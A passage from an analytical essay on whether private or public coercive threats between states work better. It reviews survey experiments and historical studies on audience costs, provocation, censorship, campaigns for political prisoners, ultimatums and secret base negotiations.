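Private threats had a larger estimated effect than public ones, but both effects were small. At these rates, it would take roughly five to seven private threats to produce one more document expressing worry. The estimate for public threats is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. The gap is somewhat clearer when the comparison includes statements by officials of every rank, but the effect of each private statement then falls to about 2%.

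Katagiri and Min also assume that when private threats and White House concern rise in the same week, the threats caused the concern. But a worried White House might ask its diplomats to see more Soviet officials, which would produce more cables about threats. The results were much the same when Katagiri and Min used the previous week's statements, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The study measures whether American officials worried, not whether they complied. The Western powers stayed in Berlin, and Khrushchev had withdrawn his first ultimatum by May 1959.

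According to Maddux and colleagues, Trager's book draws on papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet and the monarch between 1855 and 1914. British officials based far more of their conclusions about other powers' intentions on diplomacy than on military factors such as weapons building. This is compatible with the Berlin result because governments talk much more often than they mobilise, so officials could have drawn most of their conclusions from talk even if each conversation affected their views only slightly. But Sartori, who also reviewed the book, notes that Foreign Office staff may have been more likely to write about what they heard from diplomats. Military officers might have left a different record.

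### How much an audience adds

In these historical records, governments chose the channel, so a selection effect may explain part of any difference between public and private threats. Survey experiments avoid this problem. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people descriptions of invented cases, vary several details at random, and estimate how much each detail affects people's judgments.

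*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to stand firm. Public threats were more effective, but the effect was small and depended on the kinds of domestic conditions that audience cost theory emphasises, such as how hawkish a country is and how unpopular its leader is.

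Another conjoint experiment found hardly any difference between public and private threats. The wording mattered more. People found precise threats more believable, and were less inclined to believe a leader who justified a threat by appealing to reputation. Schelling thought that vague demands could make compliance less embarrassing, but vagueness may also make a threat less convincing. Private demands may therefore have an advantage, because the coercer can be exact without telling the target's public what the terms are.

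These surveys are good evidence that people don't naturally dismiss private threats as empty talk, but weaker evidence about how leaders read such threats. The respondents had never dealt with the imaginary coercer, had no intelligence reports about it, and lost nothing if they misjudged it. They also read each threat in a short, clear description, whereas a real government has to pick it out from thousands of other messages. The surveys leave out this noise, which Katagiri and Min emphasize, as well as any history of honest dealing between the two governments. But they may underestimate the credibility of public threats too, since a foreign ministry can study how much trouble a rival leader would face at home for backing down.

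Historical evidence suggests that leaders usually face little trouble at home for backing down from a public threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for cases since 1945 in which democratic leaders suffered politically for failing to carry out public threats, and found hardly any. If a coercer can back down from a public threat almost as easily as from a private one, bluffers will make public threats too, and targets will learn little from them. In the radar example, if going public raises the target's belief from 0.5 to only 0.6, rather than to 1, the private demand exerts more pressure once the target's humiliation exceeds 1, rather than 5.

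Snyder (2010), presenting the same research at a seminar, explained that audience costs are rare partly because leaders consider it imprudent to make threats that clearly commit them. This allows another reading of the finding. If leaders avoid such threats because they fear being punished for backing down, the punishment could be severe and historians would still find few examples of it. A leader who did make an unambiguous public threat would then be highly credible. On either reading, coercers seldom make the fully committing public threat that theorists compare with a private one. Their public statements are usually hedged, so a coercer that makes its demand privately gives up much less credibility than it would by forgoing a fully committing threat.

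Snyder and Borghard studied leaders who failed to carry out their own threats. Their finding favors private demands only if the target's public is harsher on a leader who gives in to a foreign threat than on one who fails to carry out a threat.

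## Do people punish a leader who yields to a foreign threat?

One way to measure this punishment is to describe the same concession to different people, vary the reason for it, and see whether they think less of a leader who made it under threat. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, come close to doing this. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, they asked people about a leader who makes concessions in a crisis, using Quek and Johnston's hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They then tested five ways of backing down:

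- promising economic sanctions instead of force;
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation;
- pointing to the damage that a conflict would do to China's development;
- accepting mediation by the United Nations;
- giving way to American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline for making concessions, but giving way to American threats lowered it below that level, especially among nationalists and hawks.

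This result supports the case for privacy, and the benefit may be larger than the drop below the baseline suggests. In an invented example, 40% of citizens would approve of a concession made without explanation, 50% of one made for the sake of the economy, and 35% of one made under threat. Approval under threat is only 5 points below the baseline, but it is 15 points below what the leader could have had by hiding the threat and citing the economy.

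In this scenario, China's dispute is with Japan, but the threat comes from the United States. Chinese citizens might resent an American threat more than a Japanese one, or they might find it easier to forgive a leader for yielding to a superpower. The experiment also made the leader's motive clear, but a real leader would probably deny having yielded.

The Chinese public does not seem to object to compromise in principle. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes a poll about China's maritime disputes in which 57% supported negotiating a compromise and 61% supported UN arbitration. Only 41% thought sending troops should be an option in a crisis over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which both China and Japan claim. A leader with a good cover story may therefore have more room to concede than nationalist slogans suggest.

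### Provocation

Threats and force sometimes make people more determined to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation. They argue that coercion makes fighting look more dangerous but also makes backing down more damaging to a country's reputation and honor. People become more willing to fight when that damage outweighs the danger.

In February 2016 they tested this on 1,761 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read about a dispute between the United States and China over military access to the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, while each other group also read about one recent incident. All participants then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

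| Incident | Would use force if necessary |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| An American pilot dies in a storm | No significant change |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision that kills the American pilot | 58% |
| China shoots down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |

The most informative comparison is between the near miss and the collision. The Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both, and respondents drew much the same conclusions about China's intentions and military strength. Yet support for force was 12 points higher after the collision. People became more determined when an American died because of another country's aggression, but not when an American died in a storm.

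This is good evidence that coercion can provoke people, but weaker evidence about spoken demands, because the large effects all involve a death. The near miss is more like a threat, because it is aggressive but harms nobody. Support for force in that group was only 6 points higher than in the group that read about no incident, and with about 350 people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

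Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang also measured support for standing firm, not disapproval of a leader who gives in. They infer that leaders would suffer at home for backing down after a provocation, and suggest this could explain why coercers often make their demands privately at first. They conclude from historical cases that incidents provoke people more when they are public and explicit. But their experiment did not vary publicity, so it can't show how much difference secrecy would make.

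Respondents also said that avoiding a conflict that could kill Americans, Chinese and others mattered most to them. Reading about the attack or the collision made them care more about punishing China and honoring the dead pilot, and less about the risk of war. The evidence that it made them care more about America's reputation was only suggestive. A leader who yields to a threat may therefore face less punishment if nobody has died, because the public has no deaths to avenge.

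Psychologists have a related idea called reactance. People who feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose may resist to reassert it, even if they would otherwise have done what the other person wanted. The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman have applied this idea to threats between states. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 sets of results, covering 10,658 people, on threatening language in health messages. They noted that earlier studies had disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. Health messages exert much milder pressure than an embargo, so findings about them may not apply to threats between states.

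If reactance does matter between states, keeping a demand private solves only part of the problem. It spares the leader public humiliation, but the leader may still feel humiliated and resent the demand as much as a voter who hears one on television. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang likewise think that concern for honor can affect leaders as well as the public.

### Foreign criticism

Publicity may also change what people think of the policy in dispute. For *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 people in China online in February 2016. Some read that an American spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and called on the government to improve them. Others read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a control group read neither.

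The American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to think women's rights in China were inadequate, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The effect was stronger among people with more national pride. Criticism from the African Union had no effect.

If demands work in the same way, a public ultimatum could make a cover story less useful. In the radar example, people who had never thought about the station might decide it was worth keeping because a foreign president wanted it closed, and then object to the closure even if they believed the equipment was old. The source of the demand would matter too. A public request from a neutral organisation might do little harm, which fits the approval Quek and Johnston found for UN mediation.

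Gruffydd-Jones then told respondents that the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people, and asked about women's rights again. The effect of the American criticism disappeared. This suggests that aiming a public demand at the government might make it less provocative. But respondents were answering the question a second time, so their answers may have changed for other reasons. The criticism also carried no threat, and a coercer that threatens an embargo would find it hard to convince people that it blames only their government.

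### When a private crisis becomes public

Other researchers have studied how people react when a secret crisis becomes public. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes a 2022 survey experiment in which respondents in 11 countries, including Australia, Singapore and the Philippines, imagined a crisis between their own country and China. Foreigners could take a wave of nationalist outrage in China as a sign that its government is serious, but Asia Society points out that they could also take it as a bluff or an attempt to distract people from problems at home.

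*Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey that gave a similar scenario to 799 experts on international affairs in nine countries. While the governments were still handling the crisis privately, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Once Chinese public opinion entered the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But publicity also pushed more experts towards a military response, or towards standing firm against economic punishment, than towards caution and compromise.

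Publicity made some experts take the threat more seriously, but it also made many of them less willing to give in to it, which is the same trade-off as in the radar example. Experts who spoke Chinese seemed less easily provoked by China's publicity, although they favored tougher policies overall.

The survey can't separate the effects of publicity and escalation, because every respondent saw the secret stage first and the crisis had escalated by the time it became public. Publicity also came with nationalist anger in China. A coercer that announced an ultimatum without such anger at home might be less convincing but also less provocative.

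### Who punishes an autocrat?

Many dictators depend on people who could remove them. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that party officials and military officers can punish an authoritarian leader for backing down much as voters punish a democratic one. This risk makes the leader's threats more believable abroad only if these elites are able and willing to act together, they disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk.

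Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because anyone who moves alone may end up in prison, though those who move with enough others may gain influence under the next leader. Much therefore depends on who controls the secret police. The officials who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev did not control the KGB and did not find out in time. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards, so they had little reason to protect him. In Argentina, members of the military junta removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

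Leaders such as Joseph Stalin and Saddam Hussein were much safer because they controlled the intelligence services. Saddam also filled senior posts with relatives and loyal associates who might lose power if he did. In data on military disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better at showing resolve than most autocracies. The exceptions included regimes built around one person, some monarchies and unstable autocracies.

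Weeks's theory concerns leaders who back down from their own threats, but elites might judge a leader who yields to a foreign threat similarly. If so, privacy should make little difference to a dictator like Saddam, who had little to fear from either the public or his ministers. A leader who answers to a politburo may have much to fear from it, but the politburo will probably know about a private demand.

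Privacy might still help such a leader by making it harder for rivals to act together. If the whole leadership has watched the leader back down on television, each official knows the others saw it too. An official who learns of a concession from a secret cable can't be sure who else knows or objects, and may be punished for asking. This follows from Weeks's account of how elites coordinate, but Weeks did not test it.

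Leaders in democracies also face elite audiences. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in the American foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500. Views on China varied, but about a quarter of those surveyed had noticed professional pressure to be hawkish. A president who quietly yielded to a Chinese threat would probably need some of these people to carry out the concession, and they might have career reasons to object to it or leak it.

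### Censoring and amplifying threats

An authoritarian government can often decide whether its people hear about foreign pressure. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights between 1979 and 2011. It mostly reported American criticism, especially when relations were tense. In January 2012 it quoted Human Rights Watch on forced relocation in Tibet, which few of its readers would otherwise have heard about. But Chinese state media did not report that Turkish ministers had accused China of genocide. This pattern makes sense if editors know that American criticism makes people more satisfied with the government, as it did in the survey.

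Censorship in the target state can reverse the argument for private demands. In the radar example, suppose the large state announces its ultimatum on television, but the neighbour's censors keep it off the news. The threat is fully credible because the large state's own public has heard it, but the neighbour's leader can yield without being punished at home. The leader would lose 10 by resisting and only 4 by conceding, so conceding is better by 6, compared with only 1 when the demand was private. A coercer might therefore do better to make its threat publicly when the target wants to comply and has good censors.

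A government with strong control of its media has some choice over how humiliating it will be to comply with a public threat. It can suppress news of the ultimatum if it wants to yield, or broadcast it if it wants to resist. But Gruffydd-Jones notes that determined Chinese internet users can get around the censors, although the authorities can often keep most people from hearing about even a prominent event, such as Liu Xiaobo's 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. A threat of war would be harder to hide than a prize, and rival officials and foreign governments would know about it even if the public did not.

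The target of a private demand has a similar choice, since it can publish the demand. In 1797 French agents privately demanded bribes from American diplomats. When President John Adams released the diplomats' reports the next year, Americans were furious and took up the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a report of a conversation between his king and the French ambassador to make the exchange look insulting, and France declared war.

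A government may stir up anger to improve its bargaining position. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that foreign governments can learn from an authoritarian government's decision to allow nationalist protests, because protests are risky for it and hard to stop. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia in 1999, killing three journalists, China's vice-president endorsed lawful demonstrations on national television. Protesters in Chengdu set fire to the American consul's residence. President Clinton apologised publicly and promised an investigation, and the Chinese government then subdued the protests (Ding 2019, *Essays in Information Economics and Political Economy*).

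Ding's model of such protests includes a small group of committed nationalists and a general public that is harder to rouse. The foreign government will make concessions only if it thinks the general public is probably taking part, but it can't tell who the protesters are. Propaganda brings more people into the streets, but if it mostly rouses the nationalists, the protests stop being convincing. A target could use protests in the same way to show a coercer that yielding would be too dangerous politically, but only if the protests look genuine.

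Amplifying a threat is also risky for a government that may later want to comply. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China and found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that spends a week denouncing an ultimatum may therefore make it too politically damaging to accept.

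Vague tough talk seems safer for a leader than an explicit threat. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about its territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats even when nothing followed, and of the argument that restraint now would bring success later. A target's leader might therefore denounce an ultimatum in general terms and comply a few months later, even if the demand was public. However, these experiments tested inaction, and people may be less forgiving of a visible concession.

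### Anger and policy

None of this shows that public anger changes what governments do. During 2025 the United States and China openly imposed tariffs and export restrictions on each other. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* describes a survey taken after that year's trade fight. It found that 73% of the Chinese public saw the United States as a national security threat, and 80% of those people, or about 58% of the whole public, cited American influence on trade and economics. Yet the two governments reached an agreement in London in June and a truce in Busan in October.

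Widespread suspicion of the United States evidently did not prevent a deal, though the survey figures alone don't show that the tariffs caused the suspicion. Both governments had put pressure on each other, so Chinese leaders could present the truce as a bargain between equals. They might have found it harder to accept a one-sided American ultimatum.

The treatment of Chinese political prisoners shows more clearly how a government responds to public pressure. Gruffydd-Jones (2021), in *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners*, studied cases from 1994 to 2017 and found that international publicity made early release more likely before a prisoner's sentencing but not afterwards. Some governments' officials have reportedly asked to negotiate over prisoners in secret because an international outcry would force them to keep the prisoners to save face, which is essentially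 the argument for private demands.

But Gruffydd-Jones found that China seemed to resist more to show strength to foreigners than to its own people. If that is also true of larger disputes, surveys of the Chinese public can't capture the main reason for refusing an open demand. A private demand could still help, because it also hides the concession from other governments. Censoring a public ultimatum wouldn't help, because the foreign governments the leaders want to impress would already have heard it.

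## Do quiet demands win more concessions?

If secrecy spares a leader humiliation, private demands should succeed more often than public ones. This is hard to check because both governments usually have reason to hide a private demand that worked. In the summer of 1939, American and British officials held secret talks about naval bases in Trinidad, Bermuda and St Lucia. *The Sound of Silence* (Brown 2012) reports that they then burned nearly all the official records at the urging of Sumner Welles, the American under-secretary of state. Neither government acknowledged the arrangement until March 1946. These talks were friendly, and a government that had given in to a threat would have had even more reason to destroy the evidence.

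Private demands that fail are easier to find than those that succeed. After a failure, the coercer may repeat the demand in public or carry out its threat, and the target may publish the message to rally its people. Historians therefore probably know about a larger share of the failures than of the successes, which makes private demands look less successful than they are.

The selection effect can bias the comparison in the opposite direction by leaving the harder cases to public ultimatums. The invented figures below show how much these two distortions can matter.

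| | Private demands that succeed | Public ultimatums that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cases | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Hard cases | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All cases | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Cases known to historians | 15 of 45 (33%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

In this example, a public ultimatum is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than a private demand, whether the case is easy or hard. Yet private demands succeed more often overall, because coercers use them mainly in easy cases. The last row shows the success rates historians would calculate if they learned of every public ultimatum, but only a quarter of the private successes and three-quarters of the private failures. Public ultimatums again have the higher rate, but only because the bias from missing records happens to be larger than the bias from using private demands in easy cases.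 With different numbers, the same two biases could hide a real advantage for private demands.

### Campaigns for political prisoners

Researchers can study campaigns for political prisoners more easily than most coercion, because they can often find out who publicised a case and whether the prisoner went free. In September 2015 the US State Department launched #Freethe20, a public campaign for twenty women imprisoned in 13 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein compared these women with two other groups.

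The first group consisted of 21 women whom officials had considered for the campaign but left out. Seven of them went free before the campaign began, and four of the other 14 were free three years after its launch. By then, 17 of the 19 named women in the campaign were free. The twentieth woman in the campaign was an unnamed prisoner in North Korea.

89% of the featured women went free, compared with 29% of those left out. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 2,000 times, but officials did not choose the women at random. The officials Myrick and Weinstein interviewed denied picking easy cases, and the countries on the final list were no weaker, on average, than those on the longer one. Still, officials probably left out women in Bahrain because of the American military presence there, and they may have avoided other difficult cases for similar reasons.

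Comparing women within the same country makes the result less striking. In five countries, officials featured one woman and left out at least one other who was still in prison. In Egypt and Russia all of these women went free, and in Eritrea none did. The featured women did better only in Syria and Uzbekistan. Some of the overall gap may therefore reflect differences between countries.

Myrick and Weinstein's second comparison group deals with this problem. It consists of women imprisoned at the same time in the countries the campaign targeted, whose cases had appeared in Amnesty International's urgent appeals. The featured women were also more likely to be released than the women in this group. However, the coding rules for the Amnesty group count a move from prison to house arrest as a release, so a release could be a small concession.

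Myrick and Weinstein conclude that the public campaign worked mainly by changing what the American government did. Embassies have other business with their host governments, such as trade or military access, and this often kept prisoners off the agenda. The campaign broke the deadlock within the bureaucracy, which allowed diplomats to press the cases privately and offer specific inducements. In their interviews with American officials and their analysis of media coverage, Myrick and Weinstein found little sign that publicity worked by embarrassing the governments that held the women, or by encouraging activists and other governments to join in.

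If this is right, the campaign combined public and private demands, so it doesn't show that public ones work better. It does suggest a benefit of publicity that the radar example leaves out. A coercer's diplomats, generals and trade officials may disagree about whether a demand is worth pressing, and a public commitment from the president could settle the argument. The target would then face a more united government, even if the important conversations took place in private.

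All three of the featured women in China went free, so a major power did make concessions. But the concessions were small, and the United States obtained them partly with inducements. That is very different from threatening a major power with an embargo unless it gives up something it considers vital.

Gruffydd-Jones's study of political prisoners in China has many more cases, all involving one powerful government. It uses a US congressional commission's database of almost 8,800 prisoners. A case counts as publicised if the *New York Times*, Amnesty International or the State Department's annual human rights report mentioned it. China often frees prisoners without announcing it, so many outcomes are unknown. This left 1,874 cases for studying release before sentencing and 789 for early release after it.

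About 11% of the detainees in the first group went free before sentencing. Publicity made this about 70% more likely, an increase of around 7 percentage points. When Gruffydd-Jones matched publicised detainees with similar unpublicised ones, the estimated increase was 11 to 17 points. After sentencing, publicity made no clear difference.

Gruffydd-Jones attributes this to how much the government wants to keep each prisoner. Local police detain many people who matter little to the leadership in Beijing, and freeing them is an easy way to stop foreign criticism. In 2010 the authorities arrested the Tibetan writer Tagyal, who had criticised the official response to an earthquake, and freed him on bail three months later after foreign protests. Another Tibetan writer, Shokjang, was arrested in 2015 after protesting against the presence of security forces in Tibet. Amnesty publicised his case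 immediately, but he served his full three-year sentence. By the time a court sentences someone, the government has often decided that it would rather put up with the criticism than release the prisoner.

Amnesty and the newspapers may have chosen prisoners who were likely to go free anyway. Gruffydd-Jones tested this with a smaller organisation, China Human Rights Defenders, which profiles similar prisoners but reaches far fewer people. Its profiles did not make release more likely. This suggests that Amnesty's wide reach mattered, though the two organisations may have chosen their cases differently.

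The study compares publicised prisoners with unpublicised ones, which is different from comparing public demands with private ones. Diplomats may have quietly raised some of the unpublicised cases, while nobody raised others at all. Prisoners in the State Department's reports almost certainly benefited from both public and private diplomacy. The result therefore shows that publicity can work better than no publicity, but the unpublicised cases may often have involved no diplomacy at all.

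Another test has the same problem. China freed more detainees before trial around the time of high-level meetings with the United States. Gruffydd-Jones treats these meetings as bursts of publicity, because journalists pay more attention to China's human rights record when they take place. But American leaders can also use the meetings to ask privately for a prisoner's release.

These cases also differ from most coercion because bad publicity is itself part of the punishment. A government that holds a political prisoner may be able to end the bad publicity by freeing the prisoner. A coercer that threatens an embargo can do the damage without any publicity, so evidence that shaming works only weakly supports making other threats in public.

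Some of the results suggest that publicity is riskier between major powers. In the earlier years of the study, a mention in a State Department report seemed to help sentenced prisoners get out early, but in later years it seemed to make early release less likely. Mentions by Amnesty and the *New York Times* made little difference throughout. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that China became less willing to give in to the United States as its own power grew. The records improved over time, which makes comparisons between periods less reliable, but this would not easily explain why only the State Department's reports became counterproductive.

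Gruffydd-Jones also cites a study that comes closer to coercion between major powers. Drury and Li (2006) found that American threats of economic sanctions in the 1990s made China less likely to release prisoners or sign human rights agreements. They thought this was because the Chinese public knew about the threats, so even a trivial concession would have looked like giving in to American pressure. Their explanation fits the case for private demands, but the failure of public threats does not show that private ones would have worked.

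### Ultimatums and threats of force

The historian Paul Gordon Lauren argued in 1972 that ultimatums raise tensions and leave governments less room to bargain. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, tested this on 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted a crisis as involving an ultimatum if one or more governments made a specific demand, backed it with a threat of force and set a deadline.

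War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and 49 of the 344 without one (14%). After adjusting for differences such as how close the countries were and whether a major power took part, Fey and Kenkel still found no clear link between ultimatums and either war or governments' satisfaction with the outcome. But 62 ultimatums are too few for a precise estimate. The adjusted results are compatible with ultimatums cutting the odds of war by about three-quarters or raising them by about 30%.

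Fey and Kenkel also give a theoretical reason to expect no difference. Suppose two countries, a coercer and a target, dispute a prize worth 100. A weak target would accept 20 rather than fight, while a strong one would fight if offered less than 40. The coercer does not know which kind it faces. It would like to give 20 to a weak target and 40 to a strong one, but it can't, because a weak target would pretend to be strong. It can offer 40 and avoid war, or offer 20 and go to war if the target is strong.

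Months of proposals and counterproposals would leave the coercer with the same choice. A coercer that negotiates as well as it can should therefore face the same risk of war as one that issues its best ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel point out that this applies only when governments choose their own negotiating format. If an outsider forced a government to negotiate differently, the result could change.

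A comparison of public and private demands could mislead for a similar reason. In the radar example, some targets would give in only to a private demand and others only to a public ultimatum. If coercers knew which kind of target they faced and chose the demand that would work, public and private demands could have the same success rate, even though switching from one to the other would make every demand fail.

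Fey and Kenkel's data can't settle whether publicity helps, since a government can deliver an ultimatum in private or in public. Their outcome is also war rather than refusal, and a crisis can end peacefully without the target complying if the coercer backs down. Some of the crises involved major powers on both sides, but the study doesn't report separate results for them.

Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats records how far each target complied, along with details such as the issue in dispute and whether the coercer displayed or used force. But it has no variable for whether the demand was public or private. More than 90% of the episodes are documented in a public news source from the time, so demands that stayed entirely secret are probably rare in the dataset.

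The cases include a few private threats. The Cuban missile crisis case includes Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin because the Soviets clearly believed he was speaking for the president. But that crisis was already public, so counting the Soviet withdrawal as a success for private demands would be misleading.

In one of Sechser's comparisons, openness seems to help the coercer. Targets fully complied with half of the threats that came with conspicuous military movements (81 of 162), but with only 12.5% of the rest (6 of 48). Large troop movements are hard to hide from the target's public. If publicity usually made yielding too humiliating, one might expect such movements to reduce compliance.

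But the missing cases could matter a great deal. If a target quietly gives in to a private message, the coercer doesn't need to move any troops and the episode may never enter the dataset. Just 36 unrecorded successes like this, fewer than one every two years, would raise the success rate for threats without military movements from 12.5% to 50%. Coercers that move troops may also be more determined, and targets may be responding to that determination rather than to the publicity.

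Threats by democracies, whose leaders supposedly find it hardest to back down in public, don't succeed more often in these data either. They succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for threats by other governments. The figures mix many kinds of threats and targets, but they provide no evidence that a large domestic audience is a big advantage.

Only 20 of the 242 pairs of coercer and target in these threats consist of two major powers. Even if historians could establish how the coercer delivered each of those threats, there would be too few to compare the channels while also allowing for differences in what was at stake.

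### Secret negotiations

Brown's study has better information on secrecy than the datasets of threats. It covers 218 rounds of negotiations between 1939 and 1971 over American military bases abroad. Brown used diplomatic archives to find out whether officials had publicly acknowledged the talks, who made concessions and whether the round ended in a signed agreement.

Publicity seems to have helped the host country bargain but made a deal less likely. Brown estimates the following probabilities for a typical round of talks, depending on whether the host had acknowledged an earlier round:

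| | Earlier talks not acknowledged | Earlier talks acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States makes concessions | 51% | 71% |
| Host makes concessions | 89% | 73% |
| Round ends in an agreement | 17.5% | 8.2% |

Brown's explanation is that publicity exposes both governments to scrutiny from other states, which puts pressure on the stronger one to compromise and gives the weaker one reason to hold out. If this also happens when one government threatens the other, a coercer should be wary of publicity, because the target is usually the weaker side. A target might get better terms by revealing a demand, but it would also risk losing the chance of a settlement.

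Denmark and Norway both negotiated with the United States over bases between 1951 and 1953. The Danish government acknowledged its talks, took a hard line and reached a stalemate, even though the Americans were more willing to make concessions to Denmark than to Norway. The Norwegians kept their talks secret, bargained more flexibly and reached an agreement. Brown presents the two countries as alike in almost every other respect, but only Norway bordered the Soviet Union. Officials feared that public talks would provoke Soviet retaliation against northern Norway. The same danger could have made the Norwegians more eager for an agreement, regardless of secrecy.

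The statistics may have a similar problem, because a government that doesn't much want an agreement may announce the talks to win support for its demands, and would be less likely to sign one even if it had kept quiet. Brown reduces this risk by looking at announcements from earlier rounds and adjusting for press coverage and previous stalemates. But a government's private reluctance is hard to measure, and the estimated effect on agreement is only just statistically significant.

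In the same data, a simple comparison of secret and acknowledged talks would make secrecy look worse than it is. Brown found that governments were less likely to acknowledge talks between two great powers. These talks were also less likely to succeed; a round had a 4.7% chance of agreement, compared with 17.5% for other talks. Some failures of secret talks therefore had more to do with how hard it is for great powers to agree than with secrecy.

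The United States was also more likely to make its demands public when it had recently defeated, occupied or ruled the other country. It openly obtained very favorable base rights from the Philippines in 1946–47 and from Japan in 1951–52 by effectively making them a condition of independence. These public demands worked, but the other governments were in a poor position to refuse. The coercer went public when it had the most leverage, which is the reverse of the invented example at the start of this section.

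Apart from a few episodes like these, the negotiations were cooperative. A host country that refused a base usually lost what the Americans were offering but did not face an attack or embargo. A host that accepted could present the base as part of its own defence, which would be much harder for a government that had dismantled something under threat. The great-power talks in the study mostly involve friendly countries such as Britain and France, so they are closer to alliance diplomacy than to coercion between rivals.

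In *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations*, Kaya Uyar (2025) studies secret talks between democratic governments and rebel groups. Talks led by senior government representatives significantly reduced rebel violence, but those led by junior ones did not. Kaya Uyar argues that a government can disown a junior official if the talks leak, so sending one does little to convince rebels that it is serious. A leak would be much more damaging at home if the official were senior, so the rebels can infer that the government would not take this risk unless it wanted a settlement.

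Spain's negotiations with the Basque separatist group ETA fit this explanation. The government hesitated to send senior officials, which angered ETA's leaders and made them more distrustful, and the ceasefire broke down. But governments may choose senior representatives when they already expect talks to go well. In that case, some of the fall in violence might have happened whoever led the talks.

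The study compares two kinds of secret talks, so it can't show whether secrecy works better than openness. Its main lesson for coercion is that who delivers a private message may matter. A coercer could send a senior official to show that its threat is serious, or that it will keep its promise to make no further demands. But if the message leaked, the target's leader would find it harder to deny that the government had received an official threat.

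A major power may need less reassurance from a senior envoy than a rebel group does, however. Rebels can fear that a government will imprison or kill them if they disarm, and they may doubt that it will ever treat them as legitimate negotiating partners. A major power already has diplomatic recognition and can usually defend itself if an agreement fails, although it could still doubt that the coercer will stop at one demand.

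### Which way the evidence leans

None of these studies isolates the effect of privacy on compliance with a threat. To do that, researchers would need to compare similar threats against similar targets, where something other than the difficulty of the case determined whether the demand was public. Brown comes closest to measuring the effect of secrecy on negotiations, but most of those negotiations involved no threat. The studies that involve threats of force don't record which threats were private.

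The evidence for publicity is strongest for small concessions, such as freeing a prisoner whom the government doesn't much want to keep. Even there, publicity may have helped partly because it gave diplomats the backing to negotiate in private. For larger concessions, Brown's results and the failure of American sanctions threats against China in the 1990s suggest that secrecy works better. Sechser's figures on military movements suggest the opposite, but they are especially likely to omit private demands that succeeded.

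The evidence slightly favours private demands when major powers threaten each other. Great powers preferred secrecy when negotiating with each other over bases, and publicity by the American government seems to have become less effective as China grew stronger. But both findings are indirect, and neither shows that China or any other major power would have accepted a serious demand made in private.

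Comparing private demands that leaked unexpectedly with similar demands that stayed secret could better show whether targets become less willing to comply once their publics know. Researchers would need records from both governments and would have to exclude leaks by officials trying to wreck a concession, since those leaks are most likely when a target is about to give in.

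## Weapons programs given up, or kept, under private pressure

Since the 1970s the United States has repeatedly pressed other governments, often in secret, to stop work that could lead to nuclear weapons. Declassified records show who delivered the threats, how the target's officials answered and who else knew. These efforts are also the closest precedents for coercion over a prestige program, a state-backed technical program that a government has presented to its people as a sign of national standing.

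The precedents are imperfect, because some of these governments hid their weapons work from their own people as well as from foreigners, so their leaders could cancel it without losing face with the public.

### How a nuclear program acquires prestige

According to O'Neill's *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (2006), a state has prestige when the members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power within the group. Prestige matters strategically when other states want to join whichever side the rest are joining. A small state choosing between two powerful neighbours then has to consider other states' opinions of them as well as its own.

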